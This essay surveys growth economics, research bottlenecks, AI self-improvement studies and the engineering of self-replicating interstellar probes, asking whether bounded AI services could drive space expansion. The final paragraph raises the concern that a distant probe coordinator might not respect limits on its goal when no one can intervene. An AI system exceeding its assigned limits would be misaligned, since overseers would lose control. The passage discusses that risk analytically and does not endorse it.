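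An article in Asterisk attributes slower productivity growth to markets that no longer reward the best firms. Suppose two firms each employ half of the workers in a market, and one produces 2 units per worker and the other 1, for an average of 1.5. A new idea raises the better firm's output to 2.2 units per worker, but its share of the workforce falls to 40 per cent. The average falls to 1.48, even though the idea was good. The article cites evidence that less productive American firms have gained share in this way, but says the reasons are unclear.

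This market explanation is weakest for chips, which are also the best case for DeLong's objection. Chip density doesn't depend on whether the best firms gain market share, yet the industry still needed 18 times as many researchers. The explanation works better for crops, because harvests depend on which seeds farmers buy. Yields could stagnate even while breeders kept producing better seeds.

Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret, and the patent office's standards can change. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 per cent in the 1970s to 12 per cent in the 2010s, and by then most came from firms in information, management and professional services. Some of these firms still design physical products, but part of the good news may come from software, and a starship also needs better materials and engines. *The Rising Returns to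 R&D* (2025), another study based on US Census data, is somewhat reassuring because it finds that returns to research also rose in manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. But it also finds that technological rivalry increased sharply. If firms gain partly at their rivals' expense, each can earn more from research without the industry advancing faster.

Bloom and Fort could both be right, because Bloom measures growth rates while Fort counts patents. If each patent adds a fixed amount to technology, researchers can produce as many patents as ever while the percentage gain from each one shrinks. Fort and colleagues note that their results predict more patents from more research, but not necessarily a higher growth rate.

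The difference affects how much AI could help. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if the main problem is a falling yield per researcher, the answer is to add more researchers, including artificial ones. If the problem lies in markets, a huge number of AI researchers might produce inventions that few firms adopt. That would seriously hinder the high productivity in Bostrom's definition of technological maturity. It would hinder space expansion less, since a government or a single company could build a starship without winning customers from its rivals.

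### What is settled

It is well established that research effort has grown enormously without making technology grow faster. Fort and colleagues find this pattern in their data, where research spending tripled after 1977 while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. Some fields, such as chips, clearly needed far more researchers to maintain the same percentage growth.

The cause of the fall is still contested, and so is the claim that science has become less disruptive. Nobody has worked out how much of the fall comes from exhausted ideas and how much from the burden of knowledge, less able researchers, wasteful institutions or weak markets. This matters a great deal for AI services, because they would largely escape the limits of human learning and talent. The record since the 1930s understates their prospects to the extent that those limits caused the fall, but it is a fair guide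 insofar as researchers have used up the easy ideas.

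## Would harder ideas stop progress or only slow it?

Even if ideas keep getting harder to find for AI services, as they have for people, research could still produce new technology indefinitely. The outcome depends mainly on what happens to research effort, and a standard equation from growth economics shows why.

### Slower and slower, but with no ceiling

Let A be the level of technology and g its growth rate per year. The equation is

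g = d × S^L × A^(−b)

S is research effort, and d is a constant that converts effort into growth. The exponent L describes the returns to effort. If L is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If L is 0.5, doubling them raises the growth rate by only 41 per cent, perhaps because they repeat one another's work. The exponent b describes how fast ideas get harder. If b is 3, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate that the same researchers produce to an eighth. Bloom and colleagues discuss the equation with L set to 1, and Charles Jones uses the full version in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022).

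Now hold S constant. Measure technology in units of today's level, so that A starts at 1, and write g0 for today's growth rate. The time needed to multiply technology by k then follows in four steps:

1. When technology reaches level A, its growth rate is g0 × A^(−b), because nothing else in the equation has changed.
2. The amount it gains per year is the growth rate times the level, or g0 × A^(1−b).
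3. A small gain dA therefore takes A^(b−1) × dA / g0 years.
4. Adding up these times from A = 1 to A = k gives a total of (k^b − 1) / (b × g0) years.

However large k is, progress keeps slowing down but still passes any given level in a finite number of years.

With b = 3, L = 1 and growth of 1 per cent a year today, multiplying technology by ten takes 999/0.03, or about 33,300 years, compared with 230 years if growth stayed at 1 per cent. But if services multiply research effort by a thousand, g0 also rises a thousandfold and the time needed falls to 33 years. With gentler values, b = 1.5 and L = 0.5, the tenfold rise takes about 2,040 years at today's effort. A thousand times the effort then speeds up growth by only about the square root of 1,000, or 32-fold, and the time falls to 65 years.

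| Technology multiplied by | b = 3, L = 1, today's effort | b = 3, L = 1, 1,000 times the effort | b = 1.5, L = 0.5, today's effort | b = 1.5, L = 0.5, 1,000 times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 233 years | 12 weeks | 122 years | 4 years |
| 10 | 33,300 years | 33 years | 2,040 years | 65 years |
| 100 | 33 million years | 33,300 years | 66,600 years | 2,100 years |

For both sets of values, the extra research effort makes growth extremely fast at first, but growth is back to 1 per cent a year by the time technology has risen tenfold. It then slows just as it would have done without services, but from a level ten times as high. To keep growing quickly, the civilisation would have to keep adding research effort.

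The table's figure of 12 weeks is unrealistic because many experiments take longer than that. The equation leaves out anything researchers can't speed up, so its shortest estimates are the least reliable.

### How good are the numbers?

A small change in b can greatly change how long a tenfold rise in technology takes. Bloom and colleagues estimate b at 3.4 for the US economy, which would lengthen the wait from 33,300 years to about 74,000. Their estimates for crops are mostly between 2.5 and 7.2, while those for individual firms are between 0.9 and 1.8. If b were 1, the same researchers would add the same absolute amount to technology every year, and the tenfold rise would take 900 years.

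Past growth constrains the ratio of b to L more tightly than it constrains either number. If growth is steady, effort must be increasing just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, so L times the growth rate of effort equals b times the growth rate of technology. US research effort grew by about 4.3 per cent a year and technology by about 1.5 per cent, which makes b roughly three times L. Jones therefore uses b of about 3 when L is 1 and about 2 when L is 3/4. A b of 1.5 with an L of 0.5 fits the same history, so economists can't easily tell a civilisation that would need 33,300 years from one that would need 2,040.

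Ideas also get harder to find much faster in some fields than in others. For computer chips, where b is only 0.2 and density was growing 35 per cent a year, the research workforce of 2014 could raise density a further millionfold in about 212 years without growing, if physics allowed it. For corn, on the least favourable of the estimates, a constant research workforce would need about 1,500 years to double yields once. A civilisation trying to reach the stars would therefore do better to rely on technologies that improve as chips do.

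In the model, A is total factor productivity, not the distance to any particular machine. It has roughly tripled in the United States since the 1930s, and in that time engineers went from propeller aircraft to landing people on the Moon. A starship might require A to reach 2 or 1,000, or it might depend on a single discovery that barely affects the average. The model shows how progress could slow without stopping, but it can't predict when the first interstellar voyage will happen.

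### What would make progress level off

Progress does level off if research effort shrinks fast enough. Jones asks what happens to growth if the world's population declines, since fewer people means fewer researchers. Birth rates in most rich countries are already too low to keep their populations constant without immigration. If effort falls by a constant fraction n each year, technology approaches a final level of

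A = (1 + b × g0 / (L × n))^(1/b)

With b = 3, L = 1, and both g0 and n at 1 per cent, the limit is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6 times today's level. A workforce that shrinks by 1 per cent a year will only ever do as much work in total as today's workforce would do in a century. A civilisation that kept its effort constant would pass the same level after 100 years and keep advancing.

The shrinking workforce causes this kind of plateau, and harder ideas only lower it. If b were zero, so that ideas never got harder, the same shrinking workforce would still cause technology to level off at about 2.7 times today's level. Jones likewise distinguishes a small population, whose living standards rise without limit at a falling rate, from a declining one, whose living standards stagnate.

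AI services weaken the link between population and research, because the number of copies at work depends on computers and electricity. A country with half its present population could still run a thousand times its present research effort. But with b at 3 and L at 1, technology would level off at about 14 times today's level if that effort then shrank by 1 per cent a year. Services can therefore prevent this plateau only if people or the services themselves keep replacing the machines that do the research.

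A finite stock of useful ideas would also put a ceiling on technology. Suppose each year's research closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap between present technology and the best that physics allows. Half the original gap would be gone after 69 years and 99.9 per cent of it after 687. More research effort would close the gap sooner but would not raise the ceiling. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones compare the search for ideas to fishing, and write that AI may be a better fisherman but "it would not change what is in the pond".

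A ceiling on progress matters here only if it lies below what space expansion needs, and there is little evidence of one close to present technology. A nearby ceiling would probably have made research productivity fall most steeply in recent decades. According to Bloom and colleagues, productivity fell by a factor of eight between the 1960s and the 2000s, but by a factor of only 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s. A much higher ceiling would not show up in these figures yet.

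Finally, there might be some step in research that AI services can never perform. If people can do it, research continues at the pace they set, so progress would slow but not stop, unless their numbers also dwindled. If neither people nor services can do it, progress would plateau only if no technology let them avoid the step.

### When better technology buys more research

The cases so far assume that research effort stays constant or falls. But better technology makes a civilisation richer and its computers cheaper, so it can usually afford more research. Suppose effort grows as A^m. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(mL − b), so as A rises, growth slows if mL is smaller than b and speeds up if mL is larger.

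With b = 3 and L = 1, if effort rises in proportion to technology (m = 1), progress still slows, but the tenfold rise takes 4,950 years instead of 33,300. If effort rises with the cube of technology (m = 3), growth stays at 1 per cent forever. If it rises with the fourth power (m = 4), growth accelerates, and technology doubles in 50 years, reaches ten times its present level after 90, and becomes infinite after 100. Technology can't actually become infinite, so the equation must fail before then, but it could describe a period of extraordinarily fast progress.

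Effort would have to respond very strongly to technology for this to happen. It might do so if machines could make everything, including more machines. Aghion and colleagues show that once AI can do all the work of producing goods, economic growth no longer depends on a growing workforce. Existing machines can build more machines, and each improvement in technology speeds this up. If AI also does all the research, growth can explode in their model even with a constant population. Services could in principle bring this about, since each factory and each research project could still be a bounded job.

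AI research is the field where technology might most easily increase research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth. If a new algorithm halves the computing power that AI researchers need, the same computers can run twice as many of them. In the paper's model, smarter AI systems would not sustain exponential growth if the number of systems at work stayed fixed.

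*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether this loop can already sustain itself, meaning that the acceleration would continue without any growth in human labour or computing power. Research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so the paper takes the return to research to be about 1. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to an index of AI capabilities. To keep the acceleration going, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. The paper's rough estimate of the actual increase is 9 per cent, based on how much AI has helped engineers since coding agents appeared.

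On these numbers, the loop would still make growth in people and computing power about 2.4 times as effective at improving algorithms, but progress would slow if that growth stopped. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the estimate is crude and that the 9 per cent has been rising, so a self-sustaining acceleration could come soon. They also expect growth spurts, in which AI improves one part of the process until that part can't be improved further. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

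Even if algorithms improved much faster, other technology might not, so a civilisation could have extremely efficient AI and still lack better reactors. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about this because they account for how different kinds of research help one another and how higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. This result depends on recent trends in AI continuing and on automation spreading fast enough to overcome bottlenecks, so the simulation is better evidence that feedback between sectors matters than that the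 change would take six years.

### Steps that nobody can hurry

Most of the dispute about explosive growth is really about bottlenecks. Suppose that a share h of the time a research programme takes has to remain at human speed, because later steps depend on it, and that services do everything else m times faster. The whole programme then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/m)

If people keep 1 per cent of the work and services do the rest a thousand times faster, the programme runs 91 times as fast. Even infinitely fast services would make it only 100 times as fast. If people keep 10 per cent, the limit is 10 times as fast.

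These limits matter less over a long future than they do for a transformation by 2035. In the harsh example with b = 3, a hundredfold speed-up still shortens the 33,300 years to 333, so the bottleneck delays the technology by centuries but doesn't prevent it.

People's share of the work could also shrink. Aghion and colleagues consider what happens if AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year. A constant number of people then works on fewer and fewer tasks, so the number of people per task grows exponentially. If this doubled effective research effort every ten years, technology would grow by a steady 2.3 per cent a year, even with b = 3 and L = 1. If automation stopped partway, the constant number of people would again limit research, and growth would fade.

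In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of "weak links", the slow steps that hold back everything else. For example, computers invert matrices at great speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This is a special difficulty for a services-only civilisation, because in Drexler's model people deliberately keep the job of choosing what research is for, and that job remains a weak link for as long as they keep it.

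How much slower services would be than a unified agent depends on what else takes time. Suppose experiments take up 20 per cent of a programme's time and nobody can shorten them. A unified agent that did everything else instantly would speed up the programme fivefold. Services that also needed people for 1 per cent of the original time would speed it up 4.8-fold. A unified agent could be much faster only where there is little to wait for besides people, as in mathematics and software.

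Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how much weak links have held back growth and use the results to simulate the future. If AI continues the broad pattern of automation since 1950, growth accelerates but is still only 2.5 per cent a year in 2075. If instead the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060. Their calculations depend on what they call a heroic measurement, which involved asking an AI research tool which tasks had been automated and when.

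Others think automation will arrive much sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to their paper, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, against 13 per cent in the fastest scenario it found in their paper. Neither side predicts a plateau. Even in the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two main simulations, growth speeds up for the next 50 years.

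Experiments may be harder to speed up than people. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that in economists' models, any number of researchers can usually be useful at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), he gives the example of a robot factory. Engineers can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many join the team, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

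Even with L as low as 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers always speed up progress tenfold. In Trammell's model, by contrast, extra researchers beyond a certain number add nothing until somebody invents a better way of dividing up the work, such as a good simulator of the factory that lets engineers test many changes at the same time. If methods of dividing up research improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, growth can still explode. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if they improve slowly enough, growth may be faster than today's without accelerating indefinitely. Nobody has measured which of these is most likely, but Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and recording when the extra ones stop helping.

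In AI research, the scarce input could be computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. In the main model, they can do so fairly well, so AI could keep improving itself with a limited supply. But computing power may still be a bottleneck if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest models. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

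Physical laws limit some technologies no matter who does the research. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and can't improve much more. Carnot's theorem limits the share of heat that an engine can turn into work. An engine running between 1,500 and 300 kelvin can never convert more than 80 per cent, so a plant that already converts 60 per cent could get at most a third more work from the same heat. If an economy needs both computing and power, the technology that is harder to improve increasingly determines how fast the economy grows.

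Even so, a civilisation can keep increasing quantity after efficiency reaches its limit. If it can't build a better power plant, it can build more of the same kind, and if it runs out of room on Earth it can put them in space.

### Two arguments for stagnation

Some people argue that progress will more or less stop, whatever the equations allow. Longtermists, for example, who give great moral weight to the far future, worry that if humanity avoids advanced AI because of its dangers, technology will stagnate permanently. People might live for another 100,000 years much as they do now, never settle space, and then die out when an asteroid hits the Earth or a supervolcano erupts. On this view, humanity would lose nearly as much of its potential as it would by going extinct early.

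The argument is right that caution can do harm if it means giving up technologies that could protect people, but it treats slow progress as no progress. If some scientific projects would take unaided researchers thousands of years, a civilisation that lasted 100,000 years would have time for many of them. With b = 3, L = 1 and today's research effort, its technology would end up about 14 times as advanced as ours. With b = 1.5 and L = 0.5, it would be about 130 times as advanced. That doesn't guarantee a starship, but in both cases the civilisation seems to move well beyond twenty-first-century technology.

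The argument also leaves out AI services as a third possibility. The comparison is between a world with advanced AI, defined as systems that can at least plan and act strategically as agents, and a world without it. A thousandfold rise in research effort from services would bring the two figures for 100,000 years to about 144 and 1,300. To show that avoiding unified agents leads to stagnation, someone would have to show that services couldn't supply such an increase, or that it wouldn't be enough.

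Magnus Vinding makes a more careful case in *The future of growth* (2017), arguing from physics that growth rates must eventually fall close to zero. He cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that if computing power kept doubling every two years, it would reach the theoretical limit for a one-kilogram computer within 250 years. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman found that the doubling couldn't continue for more than 600 years even if a civilisation spread through space at the speed of light.

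Energy use faces similar limits. If it grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would rise tenfold every century. At that rate, according to the physicist Tom Murphy, people would have to cover all the Earth's land with solar panels in under 350 years and capture the Sun's entire output within 1,350. Vinding also uses the economist Robin Hanson's argument that if the world economy kept doubling every 15 years, then in about 3,000 years every atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy the size of one person's today.

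These calculations strongly suggest that present growth rates can't last for more than a few thousand years. Vinding accepts that physicists might be wrong about the laws of nature, but he reasonably thinks this is unlikely. He is less sure about his suggestion that growth may already have peaked. The world economy grew by about 6 per cent a year in the mid-1960s and about 3 per cent when he wrote, but he acknowledges that growth could speed up again.

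However, technology can reach a very high level even if its growth rate falls close to zero. In the model with b = 3, growth has fallen to a thousandth of a per cent a year by the time technology reaches ten times its present level, but technology still hasn't met a ceiling. The physical limits are also very far away. If energy use grew at 2.3 per cent a year for 1,350 years, it would be more than ten trillion times its present level. A civilisation would have to build on an enormous scale in space to capture the Sun's whole output, and it would have to reach other stars to use their energy. Most of Vinding's limits therefore apply to a civilisation that has already achieved much of what the sceptic about services says is impossible.

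## How much new science does expansion into space need?

A limit on technology would keep a services-only civilisation at home only if that limit were below what space expansion requires. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, give one of the more detailed estimates of that requirement. They were mainly interested in why nobody has seen any aliens. They argued that a civilisation able to settle nearby stars could also reach other galaxies, so aliens from millions of galaxies have had time to reach us. To support this, they worked out how humans could travel to other galaxies.

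Their method, exploratory engineering, is to design things that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build. It assumes that humanity will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, and that any task that can be performed can be automated. They expect self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence within a few thousand years because acorns and brains already exist.

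The second assumption is almost the same as the first premise of the case for services, so the plan can't be evidence for that premise. The plan can still show how much else a civilisation would need if the premise were true.

### From Mercury to other galaxies

The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which power automated mines. The mines launch material into orbit, where factories take five years to turn half of it into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, and a tenth of that power is used to lift more material, at about 9 million joules per kilogram. On these figures, the first square kilometre provides enough power in five years to lift the material for about 670 more. Six rounds of this growth would surround the Sun with collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the machines would use up Mercury in 31 years, most of it in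 the last four.

The details matter little as long as each round produces much more than it started with. Even if processing took fifty years instead of five, the work would take only a few centuries.

The collectors then power launchers, such as long rows of electromagnets, that fire probes directly at every galaxy within reach. The launcher supplies the speed, so a probe needs fuel only to stop. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can copy itself and build other things. The replicator lands on an asteroid or planet, builds more machines and eventually launches probes to the stars around it. Probes would reach nearly every star after only two or three generations of copying.

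Armstrong and Sandberg compare three kinds of rocket for stopping. The last two columns give the time the collectors would need to gather the launch energy for a 30-gram replicator and for a 500-tonne one.

| Rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass with a 30 g replicator | Galaxies within reach | Probes | Time, 30 g | Time, 500 t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
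| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

### Which assumptions carry the result

The 30-gram replicator is the boldest of these figures. Armstrong and Sandberg base it on living things, noting that a one-gram acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a giant acorn factory. Their cautious upper limit of 500 tonnes comes from an older engineering design.

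The last column of the table covers only launch energy, which makes even the heavy version look feasible. A fission rocket able to stop a 500-tonne replicator from half the speed of light would weigh about 580 million tonnes, most of it uranium. By their estimate, Mercury contains about 3 trillion tonnes of uranium, enough for roughly 5,000 such rockets, not 231 million.

The problem is that the mass of a rocket grows exponentially with the speed it has to lose:

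launch mass / arriving mass = e^(w/u)

Here u is the speed of the exhaust and w is the speed to be lost, with a correction for relativity that is small below about a third of light speed. For Armstrong and Sandberg's fission rocket, u is about 4 per cent of light speed, so stopping from half of light speed takes about a million kilograms at launch for each kilogram that arrives. If the reactor released half as much energy from its fuel, the rocket for a 30-gram replicator would grow from 31 tonnes to about 9,600 tonnes. They acknowledge that rocket efficiency is one of the two weakest points of their design.

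Fuel also has to last the whole journey. The fusion figures assume a mixture of deuterium and tritium, but half of any tritium decays in about 12 years, so the probe would have to make tritium on arrival or use a different reaction. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, which is a problem on the way to the farthest galaxies.

The other weak point is dust. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about 1.5 billionths of a gram would strike with the energy of a grenade, which they suppose is the most a probe could survive. If a probe can expect to meet x such grains, about e^x probes have to set out for one to arrive. For the farthest galaxies x is about 3.4, which means roughly 31 probes, and they round this up to 40. But this assumes that each probe can fold itself into a cross-section of one square centimetre. With two square centimetres the number is about 940, and with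 ten it is over 700 trillion. A 35-tonne fission probe made of solid uranium would have to be 18 kilometres long to have a cross-section of one square centimetre. They leave out shields, which might help.

The launcher gets less attention than it deserves. Even at 10,000 times the Earth's gravity, a probe would have to accelerate over about 140 million kilometres, nearly the distance from the Earth to the Sun, to reach half the speed of light. Lasers or particle beams could push a probe without a launcher that long, but nobody has built any that are close to powerful enough.

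Almost all of this gets easier at lower speeds. To stop from a tenth of light speed, the same fission rocket needs about 12.5 kilograms at launch for each kilogram that arrives. A probe with a 500-tonne replicator would weigh about 6,300 tonnes at launch. Launching it would take about as much energy as the world now uses in nine years, and 6,000 square kilometres of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun could gather that in a decade. The probe would reach the nearest star in a little over 40 years. A dust grain would have to be about 1,200 times heavier to hit it as hard.

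A civilisation can settle its neighbouring stars without surrounding the Sun or building a replicator the size of an acorn. Those are requirements for sending probes to a hundred million galaxies at once.

### Machines that copy themselves

At any speed, the plan needs machines that can build an industry from rock. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) contains a design from a 1980 summer study for such a system, which starts with a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes how it would work. Robots melt lunar soil into paving slabs and dig more soil for a chemical plant to separate into its elements. Other machines make parts from these elements, and robots assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells. The designers assumed that the factory could copy itself in a year, so it could grow a thousandfold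 in ten years.

The hardest requirement is closure, meaning the factory can make everything it needs, including the parts of the machines that make the parts. Earlier designs had reached at most 90 to 96 per cent closure by mass. At 96 per cent, each new 100-ton factory needs 4 tons from Earth, so a thousand factories need 4,000 tons, and the shipments double whenever the industry does. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) calls nearly full closure vastly easier than full closure, because making computer chips takes heavy, advanced equipment. Industry in the solar system can import the missing few per cent at some expense, but at another star growth stops when the imported parts run out.

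NASA's team aimed for 100 per cent self-replication and allowed seven tons for a chip factory. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) designed a probe of about 70 kilograms that could copy roughly 70 per cent of its own mass from asteroids, mostly structures and mechanical parts. Its chips, solar cells and optical equipment would come from Earth, so a million copies would need about 23,000 tonnes of imported parts. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that common lunar minerals, with some asteroid material, are enough for full physical closure. That would address the supply of elements, but the chip factory would still have to be built.

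Robert Freitas also produced the 500-tonne design that Armstrong and Sandberg use as their upper limit. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes a 443-tonne seed that lands on a moon of a giant planet. The seed grows into a 346,000-tonne factory over 500 years, and the factory then builds and fuels a copy of the original starship over another 500. Thirteen kinds of robot do the work, including miners and balloons that collect fusion fuel from the planet's atmosphere. Without the factory stage, the seed would need about 390,000 years to build the ship.

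Freitas's seed would double in size about every 52 years, while NASA's lunar factory would double every year. Nobody has built either. The gap between the two estimates shows how little anyone knows about the speed of such machines, but even the slower one would be fast enough to settle a galaxy.

A factory that runs for a thousand years also has to keep working as its parts fail. Freitas assigns 7,700 robots to repairs and stores the building instructions in six separate memories, three of them buried on the far side of the moon. Before using an instruction, the computers compare two copies and check a third if the two differ. Each memory holds about 9 trillion bits. If one bit in a million went wrong in each copy, a single copy would contain about 9 million errors, but taking the majority of three copies would leave about 27. Storing the instructions has become much easier. Freitas allowed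 about nine tonnes for each memory, and a card weighing less than a gram now holds as much.

Worn bearings and cracked furnaces are harder to repair than corrupted data. No machine has run for centuries while making its own spare parts. Voyager 1 was still sending data more than 45 years after launch, but it had no factory to maintain.

### Could the machines be tiny?

The lightest replicators would depend on molecular manufacturing, which Drexler studied long before he worked on AI services. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he analysed machines that would build products by positioning reactive molecules so that they bond exactly where the designer wants. The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley objected that such machines would need "fingers" too fat to work in so small a space and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers for single atoms, and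 that ribosomes, the parts of living cells that assemble proteins, already build large molecules piece by piece.

Ribosomes prove that molecular machines can copy themselves from the soft materials of life with the right chemicals around them, but not that similar machines could make steel or diamond from an asteroid. Armstrong and Sandberg say that finding a design consistent with physics is the easy part, and that no present engineering path leads to the smallest replicator they mention. If Smalley was right, replicators might weigh tonnes instead of grams. Distant galaxies would then be much harder to reach, but nearby stars would not.

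### What engineers have and haven't shown

By 2026, machines had done many of the separate jobs needed for expansion into space, on a small scale. Space probes have brought samples back from asteroids, astronauts have made plastic parts with 3D printers in orbit, and a company has printed an object from powdered meteorite. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) lists a device that made oxygen from carbon dioxide on Mars, but reports only ground tests of processing lunar material. On Earth, automated laboratories still rely on people to prepare and load materials.

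The table separates what engineers have shown from what known physics allows and what might depend on scientific discoveries.

| Stage | Shown by 2026 | Allowed by known physics, not yet engineered | Might need new science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | Small samples from asteroids; oxygen from Martian air | Unattended mines and smelters on Mercury | Nothing known |
| Self-replication | Living cells; robots that assemble copies from ready-made parts | A factory that makes all its parts, including chips | A 30-gram replicator that can live on rock |
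| Collecting sunlight | Solar panels and small solar sails in space | Thousands of square kilometres of collectors, and later a swarm around the Sun | Nothing known |
| Launch | Electromagnetic guns and lasers far too weak for the task | Launchers that reach 10 to 50% of light speed | Nothing known |
| Crossing space | Spacecraft that work for decades | Dust shields; repair over centuries | Better measurements of dust between galaxies |
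| Slowing down | Fission reactors on the ground; billionths of a gram of antimatter | Rockets with exhaust at 4 to 8% of light speed | Nothing known |
| Landing and copying | Rovers that drive without help over mapped ground | Finding ore and adapting a factory to it without help | Perhaps a better understanding of how to make AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions |
| Keeping people alive | Crews in orbit who depend on supplies from Earth | Large rotating habitats | Closed ecosystems that stay stable for centuries |

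The last column contains mostly biology, chemistry, measurement and computer science, and almost no new laws of nature. This matters for the worry that ideas are becoming harder to find, because a civilisation could discover nothing more in fundamental physics and still build everything needed for a slow probe.

However, an item's place in the middle column doesn't guarantee that it can be built. Engineers have understood the physics of fusion for decades and still have no fusion rocket. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves mention three areas where the limits might be low: what machines can automate, how fast large objects can travel, and how long complicated equipment can keep working.

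### Does distance force the use of agents?

A radio signal takes 4.2 years to reach the nearest star, so a probe there would receive a reply from Earth about eight and a half years after sending a question. For a probe in the Andromeda galaxy, the delay would be five million years. People can't supervise such probes from Earth, which seems to favour a unified agent.

*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) sorts probes by how much they must decide for themselves. An "Explorer" carries out a predefined mission in a star system whose properties are already known, and it can make spare parts from stored designs. By the paper's definition, it isn't an agent. A "Philosopher" sets its own research goals and designs new equipment on the spot, and a "Founder" builds places for people to live.

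Hein and Baxter class self-replicating probes as Philosophers, but a machine can copy itself without setting goals or designing anything. NASA's report describes the mathematician John von Neumann's imaginary replicator, which picks parts from a store and joins them by following instructions on a tape, "without really understanding what it is doing".

Suppose people at home send a probe with orders to land on one asteroid less than ten kilometres across, build one factory and one radio receiver, make no more than 100 copies, touch no other body, and stop after 500 years. The job has a definite result, limited resources and a deadline. It is also a small part of settling the galaxy, and no system on board chooses what to attempt next. The probe therefore meets this report's definition of an AI service, even though it works alone for 500 years.

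Expansion becomes harder when an asteroid differs from what the programme was designed for. Hein and Baxter think the main challenge for a self-replicating probe's AI is adapting the probe's design to the materials it finds, since different rocks need different mining and refining methods. They also argue that a system trained on our solar system would be nearly useless in sufficiently different surroundings. They were writing about the AI of 2018, and today's general models handle unfamiliar problems much better, but nobody has tested one on an unknown world.

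Even in our own solar system, missions have run into problems their designers did not plan for. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) recalls that the asteroid Bennu was so rocky that engineers had to abandon the laser-based navigation they had planned for touchdown. On Mars, the InSight lander's heat probe failed to dig to its intended depth, and the first rock that the Perseverance rover drilled crumbled to powder. Perseverance has driven about 90 per cent of its distance autonomously, but its longest stretch without help from Earth is only hundreds of metres. When the rover Opportunity got stuck in a sand ripple in 2005, people needed 39 Martian days to work out how to free it. At the nearest star, a similar rescue would take 85 years if it needed ten exchanges of messages with Earth.

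Ono and colleagues conclude that missions to distant worlds need spacecraft that can form and test their own hypotheses, because a series of separate missions to the outer solar system would take centuries. Their argument supports giving probes much more autonomy, but it doesn't show that probes need open-ended goals, since each proposed mission has a destination, a set of instruments and an end.

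A services-only civilisation could reduce the number of problems a probe must solve alone. It could send cheap scouts first and design each factory for a known asteroid. It could also practise on hundreds of different asteroids near home. The probe could stop and ask for help whenever it met something its instructions didn't cover. Fifty questions from the nearest star would add about 420 years, which would slow expansion but not prevent it.

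The answers could include new abilities. According to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, Frank Tipler pointed out in 1980 that a replicator can't really become obsolete, because people can radio it instructions for the latest devices after it arrives. Hein and Baxter similarly suggest sending updated AI by signal. A probe therefore needs to bring only a factory and a receiver, since people can transmit the services to it later at the speed of light.

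Sending many probes can also make up for rigid programming. If a fixed programme worked in only a tenth of star systems, and failures were independent, 44 probes sent to different systems would have a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. But if every copy contains the same mistake about how metal behaves in weak gravity, all 44 will fail.

A probe sent to another galaxy could not usefully ask for help, and scouts would take millions of years to report. The probe would have to carry all its services and something to coordinate them for centuries. That coordinator would have most of the features of a unified agent, and would remain a service only because its goal was limited. Critics who doubt that a capable system will respect such limits would trust this case least, because nobody could intervene.

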